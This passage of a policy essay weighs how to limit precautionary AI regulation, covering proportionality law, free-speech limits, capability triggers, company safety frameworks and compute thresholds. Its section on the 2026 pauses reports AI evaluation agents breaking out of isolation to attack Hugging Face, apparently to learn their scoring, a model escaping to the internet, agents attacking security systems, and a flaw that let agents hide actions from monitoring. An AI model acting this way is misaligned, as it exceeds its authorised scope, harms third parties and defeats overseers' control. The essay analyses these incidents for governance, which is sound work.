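To apply these tests, a government first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent. If it acts on any plausible mechanism for harm, a worldwide halt to AI fails, because enforcing the halt could plausibly start a nuclear war. The government can then look for a higher standard that the evidence for the AI danger meets but the evidence for the war does not. If the two dangers are equally well supported, no such standard exists, and the principle can't recommend the halt. Counting extinction as a greater loss doesn't change this result, because the test compares the evidence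 for the two dangers, not their size.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on the precautionary principle in 2000. Sunstein describes four of the six criteria, which say that a precautionary measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, apply without discrimination, be consistent with similar earlier measures, and rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials also need a scientific evaluation of the possible harm before they invoke the principle. Sunstein found most of this sensible, but he objected to the Commission's view that health takes precedence over economic considerations, because a slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense.

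### An audit duty and a ban on open weights

Steel's two tests can give different results for different AI measures. For example, if the harm is an epidemic that somebody designs with a model's help, possible precautions include a duty to let outside examiners test frontier models before release and a ban on publishing the weights of such models.

The audit duty probably passes the consistency test. Examiners who look for dangerous biological knowledge could leak what they find, or thieves could use the examiners' access to steal the weights. But a government can inspect the examiners' security and require them to work on the developer's own machines.

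An audit's efficiency is less certain. If developers test thoroughly and report honestly without supervision, a disclosure rule would meet the same safety target at lower cost than an audit. People will disagree about whether developers would do this, depending on how much they trust the companies. They also disagree about how much a test before release reveals. If it reveals little, an audit misses the target whatever it costs, and the government has to consider a stronger measure.

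The ban is harder to defend on consistency. Its opponents argue that independent researchers need open weights to find flaws and develop defences, so the ban could leave society less able to stop an epidemic. If the evidence for this is as good as the evidence that an open model would help an attacker, the principle rules out the ban too. Whether it does depends largely on how much an open model adds to what attackers can already do, which is disputed.

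The obvious alternative to a blanket ban is to test each model and forbid publication only of those with dangerous abilities. If the tests work, this protects people just as well and leaves the other models open, so the blanket ban fails on efficiency. Proponents of a ban can answer that tests miss dangerous abilities, that users can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that nobody can recall it afterwards. More reliable tests therefore strengthen the case for an audit duty and weaken the case for a blanket ban.

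The result also depends on how many decisions a government considers together. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests that the principle would probably favour each release considered alone, because its benefits are significant and the very small risk it adds may not trigger the principle. But the principle would probably recommend caution about the whole series, because the releases together add plenty of risk. The principle does not determine whether to assess releases separately or together, and Buffon's cut-off for small probabilities had the same defect. A campaigner for a ban will want to count the whole series, which is reasonable as long as she also counts the benefits of every release the ban would prevent.

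### Proportionality review in the European Union

Proportionality is a binding legal requirement in the European Union, so an advocate of restriction can't reject it as easily as she can reject Gardiner's conditions or Steel's tests. An EU measure must be suitable, meaning that it contributes effectively and consistently to a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

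*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these requirements to the narrow question of how much testing regulators may demand under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. The paper's two lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

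One paper compares three ways of testing whether an attacker could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run because it shows the model which code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous, but success is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but needs several computer systems to run. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and require a harder one only if the model did well.

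All three methods include tests that count as necessary because no less burdensome test would provide as much information. The necessity requirement therefore rules out wasteful testing, but it doesn't determine how much information a regulator should want. Regulators have to decide that by balancing, and Mougan and colleagues say there is no established scientific method for doing so. Precaution is also a binding principle in EU law, and they think it gives considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimates, though a developer could fairly ask how confident evaluators need to be.

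EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical judgments of this kind. A judge would probably strike down a useless test or a plainly excessive one, but would leave many contested cases to the regulator. Mougan and colleagues don't apply the requirements to bans, where the burdens are greater and the benefits harder to measure.

Precaution can also hinder research that would reduce uncertainty. One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, Davies and Vinders (2025) found that people use the EU's precautionary principle to argue against research on it, although more research is usually a precautionary response itself. A limit on AI research would raise the same difficulty if it stopped people from studying how to make AI safe.

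### Free speech and agency powers in the United States

American courts can apply a different limit, the First Amendment's protection of freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how it might affect AI restrictions. They work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and want legislators to write restrictions that will survive in court.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to express ideas to one another. They think it probably does protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. As they read the case, the courts protected the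 program because he used it to communicate with other researchers, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form that only a machine reads.

*Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. An opponent could argue that a language model exists to produce expression, so nobody can separate what it does from what it expresses. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong protection. But if they are right about weights, the First Amendment would do little to stop a ban on publishing weights.

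If courts do protect models as speech, requiring a licence to release one would be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it takes place. Courts accept a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. They would reject a licensing requirement that let an official refuse for any reason.

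How strictly a court would review safety tests depends on what the tests examine. A test for bioweapon instructions examines the content of a model's output, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts review rules that don't single out particular content less strictly, and such rules needn't be the least restrictive option.

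Neither test requires the harm to be imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and it didn't require the government to prove that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher infer that a speculative future harm can be a compelling reason for a restriction, though they expect some judges to find loss of control too abstract.

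Limits on publishing research face a much harder test. Mark and Scher classify an enforced secrecy rule as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. In 1979 a district court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

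Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence to restrain AI research, because it has no demonstration of AI's destructive power to cite. They wrote before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, but those incidents fall far short of irreparable damage to the nation. Their conclusion about evidence is more credible because it counts against a policy they support. It also conflicts directly with the lead-time argument, because a court would demand proof of immediate damage and that argument's proponents want to act before anyone can have such proof.

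The First Amendment protects expression, however, and doesn't limit a measure merely because it is far-reaching. According to Mark and Scher, it doesn't cover computer hardware. A government might therefore face fewer free-speech obstacles to monitoring every AI chip in the country than to stopping one scientist from publishing a paper.

American administrative law adds another limit. Since a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *West Virginia v. EPA*, agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to regulate questions of major economic or political significance. No agency has such authority over frontier models in general. Even if Congress passed a law granting it, an agency would normally submit its draft rule for a White House review of up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 180 days, and submit the final rule for another review of up to 90 days. These steps can take almost a year,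 not counting the time to write the rule.

Mark and Scher urge Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review, and note that Congress can also waive the comment period. The delays these steps cause restrain an agency only as long as Congress keeps them, and the lead-time argument is a reason to remove them.

### When the harm is extinction

Critics of early restriction can reply that proportionality sets no limit when the feared harm is extinction, because no burden will look excessive by comparison. Some defenders of precaution come close to admitting this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Petrenko and McArthur argue that the probability of a harm becomes almost irrelevant when the harm is great enough and scientifically plausible.

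The reply is strong against balancing, unless the balance counts only the risk that the measure removes, as the corrected expected-value test does. It is weaker against suitability and necessity, because a measure can fail either test however bad the harm is. A voluntary licensing scheme won't stop a reckless company, so it is unsuitable for that purpose even if extinction is at stake. A compute cap is unnecessary if licensing achieves the same safety with a smaller burden.

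The necessity test rules out more measures when the government accepts a higher level of risk. In the earlier invented example, the risk was already down to 0.5% before the government considered a compute cap or a worldwide halt. If the government's target is 0.5%, both are unnecessary, even for someone who considers extinction infinitely bad. If the target is 0.35%, the halt is necessary because no other measure meets it.

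Someone who fears extinction enough will choose the lowest available risk target. To defend a higher one, a government has to argue that the remaining reduction in risk isn't worth a halt, which means weighing benefits against harms again. It can therefore use the suitability and necessity tests to reject useless or needlessly restrictive measures however high the stakes, but it can't use them to decide when to stop adding measures that work.

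Tests that concern evidence are harder to override by appealing to high stakes. Steel's consistency test rules out a halt if the evidence that the halt would cause a catastrophe is as good as the evidence for the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. American courts likewise require proof of immediate damage before the government can suppress a publication. But the judge in the *Progressive* case let the government block publication because he thought a hydrogen bomb could destroy the right to life along with the right to free speech. A judge who feared AI as much might allow a similar restraint.

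## Restrictions that wait for a test result

Under a capability trigger, a developer or a government builds a safeguard in advance but applies it only when a model produces a stated test result. This matches the response to the evidence, as Sunstein advises, without starting too late. It is also proponents' most direct answer to the demand for a limiting principle, because a model that doesn't produce the result faces no restriction, however frightening the forecasts are.

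### How a capability trigger works

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation organisation METR, calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they aren't ready. His Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The example has five steps.

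1. Name the dangerous capability. Here, the model can advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience, so well that the person has a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. Choose a test. Ideally, evaluators would give the model to a group of such people, give a second group only textbooks and search engines, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators might have volunteers work with a harmless pathogen, or simply ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.
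3. Set the result that counts. Most practical tests are easier than making a weapon, so a poor score is reassuring but a good score settles little. A developer can allow for this by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near, which leaves a buffer.
4. Prepare the safeguard. The developer needs a product that a determined attacker can't trick into helping, and enough security to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights.
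5. Apply the safeguard when the result appears. A developer that can't do so should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguard then too, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than the tests. The commitment doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction, so it also avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates.

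However, a trigger determines when a restriction starts, not how large it is. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* uses the same form for a treaty under which powerful countries would check on one another and prevent anyone from building uncontrollable AI. A test result could trigger a content filter or a worldwide halt, so the size of the response needs its own justification, such as the corrected expected-value test. Karnofsky accepts this for open weights. He writes that a risk might justify tighter security for a company's private model without justifying the loss of a public one, because open models have especially large benefits.

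Anthropic and OpenAI both published rules of this kind in 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches a "Critical" one. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for AI systems that could help people make known or novel weapons, sabotage important work, or automate research.

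### When a test cannot rule a capability out

Developers have applied safeguards without the test result that was supposed to trigger them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 measures, a set of stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but said it could no longer rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

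In August 2026, the same thing happened at the next capability level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls.

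A clean test result becomes less reassuring as models improve and more of them have dangerous capabilities. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of the models that don't. In an early generation, one model in a thousand has the capability, so a model that passes has about a one in 4,700 chance of being dangerous. In a later generation, one model in ten has it. Out of 1,000 of these later models, the test misses 20 dangerous ones and clears 855 harmless ones, so a model that passes has about a one in 44 chance of being dangerous.

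If the rule restricts only the models that the test flags, the 875 models that passed are unrestricted. If it instead restricts every model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, all 1,000 are restricted, whatever their test results. A developer that says it cannot rule a capability out has moved from something like the first rule to something like the second. The developer now has to show that the model isn't dangerous, whereas before somebody had to show that it was.

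Karnofsky wrote that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has a dangerous capability. If a model had to be proven free of dangerous capabilities to avoid the restriction, every model would face it, and the trigger would not limit which models are restricted. A proponent can restore a limit by saying how much doubt is acceptable, but the companies haven't put a number on it. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

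Anthropic had already shifted the burden of proof in writing in October 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model is far enough from the thresholds. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or might be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change made the limit harder to check, because an outsider can see whether a model got a stated score but has to judge whether an argument is strong enough.

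In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company was stricter about AI that improves itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely".

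At this point no test result is needed to start a restriction, because it applies until somebody makes the case for lifting it. This is close to the strong precautionary principle, which usually means that nothing dangerous can ever proceed. OpenAI avoids that consequence by treating a fully rigorous safety case as an aspiration rather than a requirement, so how much the rule restricts depends on how much rigour the reviewers demand.

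The upward limit still partly holds. Models that clearly lack a capability are still left unrestricted, and the safeguards imposed under uncertainty have mostly been modest. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, for example, both stayed on the market. A 2.3% chance of danger may well justify a filter on weapons questions that barely inconveniences users, but it would be a poor reason for a worldwide halt. A consistent proponent should therefore demand more evidence before applying a more burdensome safeguard. If a government used the "cannot rule out" standard to justify a halt as well as a filter, it would remove the limit entirely.

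Even the safeguards for one model can have drawbacks, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. The precaution with Astra at least didn't rest on doubt for long, because within 25 days OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that the model was Critical.

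A developer in doubt doesn't always declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its main threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It wrote that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Users and critics had to take the determination largely on trust.

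### When the result appears and the developer carries on

The promised restriction also needs to follow when the test result appears. Otherwise, the trigger offers critics of regulation a limit but gives little protection to anyone who fears the danger.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if necessary. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay only for models that cross its threshold for automated research, and only in two situations. It will delay while it has a significant lead over its competitors or, if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, until its own are at least as good.

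Under the rewrite, Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, whatever other companies do. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to a pause in those cases.

Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Carlsmith's example of two racing countries has the same structure. Karnofsky had already suggested in 2024 that early commitments could contain an escape clause for this situation. The argument is sound if the rivals would in fact continue and are less careful. But every company can say this about the others, and if they all do, no company's trigger leads to a pause.

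Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but judged that it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This is a version of the lead-time argument, used here to loosen a restriction. A critic who thinks unobserved dangers are a poor reason to add rules should be equally wary of them as a reason to drop rules.

OpenAI also changed its rule for dangerous models. Under its 2023 framework, the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. By April 2025 the framework had replaced those limits with a requirement for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, so the company could release a model rated "critical" if it judged the safeguards good enough.

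On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and cleared it for release in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026). During tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers initially got access for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow.

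The trigger arguably worked. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and strengthened its protections. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Automatic filters and other defences backed up those refusals. A capability trigger does not require a ban, and the release was consistent with the framework as it stood.

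But much depends on who judges the safeguards. At OpenAI an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Anthropic the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision. The people who decide whether a safeguard is sufficient therefore work for, or oversee, the company that loses money if it isn't. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Karnofsky himself didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to back the commitments.

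A developer can also redefine a capability as its models approach it. In 2024 Anthropic decided that autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, didn't require stronger safeguards at the level it had first chosen. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more tests. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research, part of which concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI's help only keeps progress at its former rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without it. The company says it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

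Neither change proves bad faith. Anyone writing a rule about technology that doesn't exist yet will get some details wrong, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse. But when the company that makes a change also benefits from it, an outsider can't easily tell a correction from an excuse.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes this point in arguing for caution. It lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their goals. Models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and development has continued. The essay concludes that AI companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate.

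The complaint is strongest as a prediction that people will get used to each new ability and stop treating it as alarming. It is a much weaker case for a pause, because it omits three of the five steps. Nobody in 2020 chose a test, set the result that would count or prepared a safeguard. The phrase "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior" could describe a contrived laboratory result as well as a real danger. If ignorance about safeguards is itself a reason to stop, any alarming behaviour can justify a halt, so the trigger no longer limits the response.

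### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses of 2026

The pauses of summer 2026 began with an incident, not a capability test. OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can attack software. From 11 to 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later found in an independent investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

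No OpenAI model had received the framework's highest rating, Critical, when the damage occurred. Astra, which later became the first to receive it, wasn't involved. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, but the break-in also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well the company had contained them. OpenAI later used the evaluation's hardest tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none.

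OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as evidence of growing risk. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, also reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

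OpenAI stopped different activities for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | From 7 August, with no stated length | Meeting the new controls |
| Some frontier training, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
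| A large reinforcement learning run | The same break-in | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The September pause followed a new escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI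 fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

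Two restrictions outlasted the September pause. OpenAI didn't go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also now trains frontier models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company hasn't said what those improvements would be.

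Critics who predicted that companies would never slow down without a law were wrong about OpenAI in 2026. But the company chose the length and scope of each pause, and its longest pause with a known end delayed one large run by only weeks. These pauses are weak evidence about whether it would accept a year-long one while rivals carried on.

### What an observed incident changes

When the lead-time argument was first made, nobody had seen the harm it warned about. Since the Hugging Face break-in, proponents can point to AI agents that attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases weaken the charge that it is unfalsifiable, because years of widespread use without such incidents would have counted against at least part of the argument. They also make it harder to dismiss warnings about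 agents breaking out of their restrictions as science fiction.

The July break-in provides much less evidence about extinction. Breaking into a company's servers is a long way from taking control of a country or killing everyone in it. The agents were apparently trying to find out how an evaluation scored them, which doesn't show that they had goals beyond it. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% before July could reasonably raise the estimate, but the incident doesn't determine by how much. An argument that goes from the break-in to a catastrophe still has to rely on claims about systems that don't exist.

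A critic can use the incidents against the lead-time argument. As in older industries, an accident came first, the damage was limited, and the company strengthened its defences within weeks rather than years, so waiting for evidence wasn't disastrous. If AI accidents continue to start small, governments can learn from them as they did from aircraft accidents.

Proponents can answer that the August repairs did not prevent another escape in September. OpenAI needed a second pause, and its own agents then found further ways out. Proponents can also point out that a treaty takes years, even if a company can rebuild its test environment in weeks. The dispute depends on whether failures will get gradually worse, so that each gives warning of the next, or whether a small accident could be followed directly by one that nobody can reverse. The incidents of 2026 are what we would expect under either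 view.

An incident can still provide a limit that forecasts don't, because any proposed restriction can be judged by whether it would have prevented the incident. Cutting test systems off from the internet would have done so if the barrier held, as would monitoring that stops agents when they leave their assigned task. A ban on open weights would not have helped, since the agents were running inside the company that built them. A worldwide halt would have prevented the incident, but so would a ban on cybersecurity evaluations, so the necessity test from proportionality law is also needed to rule out excessive restrictions. Under that test, a halt is unnecessary as long as isolation and monitoring would contain the agents with much less disruption. This reasoning depends on containment keeping up with the models, and OpenAI's red-teaming agents got out of environments that OpenAI had rebuilt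 to hold them.

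## Compute limits and the effect of better algorithms

A capability trigger works only once there is a model to test. A government that wants to act before training starts needs a quantity it can know in advance, and most have chosen training compute. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The threshold gives a clear limit, because everybody can agree that 10^24 is less than 10^25, but it does not fix how capable a model can be. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods, lets developers train a model of given ability with less compute, so the same threshold allows more capable models every year.

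### Why laws count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can avoid these duties by showing that the model doesn't pose such a risk. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

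Heim and Koessler defend such lines in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate the compute before they start, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data. Evading the threshold is hard because, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a worse model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. At the rental price they assume, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

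The connection between compute and danger is much looser. More compute usually reduces a model's errors in predicting its data, fewer errors usually mean more ability, and more ability usually means more ways to do harm, but each step has exceptions. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly makes a thorough assessment only if a contaminant exceeds some concentration.

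They also propose a rule that would work as a limiting principle. Duties that depend on cruder measures should be less burdensome and more provisional, and stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Under this rule, 10^25 FLOP can justify a duty to test a model but can't by itself justify a ban. It can also justify precautions such as extra security, provided the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

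The AI researcher Sara Hooker was much more critical in 2024. She called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Heim and Koessler answer that she overlooks how limited a role thresholds play in existing laws. That is a fair answer for the AI Act, under which a developer wrongly covered by the threshold has to run some tests and can then argue for an exemption. It wouldn't be a good answer for a law that banned training above the threshold, and it doesn't address dangerous models below it.

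In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models also do better the longer they work on a question, so how dangerous they are depends partly on inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model, which a training threshold doesn't count. Distillation leaves another gap, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get comparable ability with much less compute.

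Even how to count compute is disputed. Developers need to know whether to include the compute they use to generate artificial training data, or on a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. Suppose an AI model above the threshold discovers a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the new model. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice is out of date, because by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total and expected that share to grow. The AI Act counts all training together, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks one would have to stretch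 its wording quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

### Lines that rise and lines that fall

A legislator may adopt a compute threshold to cover only the largest developers, or to cover every model above a certain level of ability. One number can serve both purposes when the law passes, but only for a short time.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. By Heim and Koessler's count, perhaps a dozen at most had passed 10^25 by mid-2024, and none was known to have passed 10^26. A law meant to cover only the few largest models therefore needs a rising threshold. The compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so the threshold would have to rise about that fast to stay near the frontier. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability has to fall as algorithms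 improve, by a factor of three a year on one widely used estimate. If both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, after three years the rising one is at 6.4 × 10^26 and the falling one is at 3.7 × 10^23, about 1,700 times lower.

The AI Act doesn't clearly choose between these purposes. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission could cite that requirement to lower the threshold or to raise it, which keeping up with the state of the art suggests. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also let more small firms build capable models, and sparing those firms is a reason to raise it. As Heim and Koessler note, more efficient hardware lets more people afford a given amount of compute but doesn't change what that compute can do.

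Heim and Koessler don't think that a safety regulator must always lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The threshold can stay the same or rise if tests show that the models in question are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. Algorithmic progress only sets the fastest rate at which the threshold might have to fall. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number. This is sensible, but the power to change both doesn't limit anything until somebody says what the threshold is for.

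A legislator who wants to regulate only the largest developers may have a better measure than compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which a company's duties depend on its own characteristics rather than those of its models. Their sample wording covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. American law already regulates many banks and insurers by their size and other characteristics, because their products change too quickly for regulators to approve one at a time.

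Under this approach, nobody has to decide what counts as training or when an altered model becomes a new one. Regulators can also examine dangers that no model threshold covers, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee. A company might try to split itself up to stay below $1 billion, but courts have long treated related firms as one where necessary, and very few companies are large enough to have a reason to try. The group of companies that spend this much also changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often.

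Entity-based regulation therefore sets a fairly stable limit on who is regulated, but no limit on what regulators may demand. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, and commit themselves only to requiring some form of transparency.

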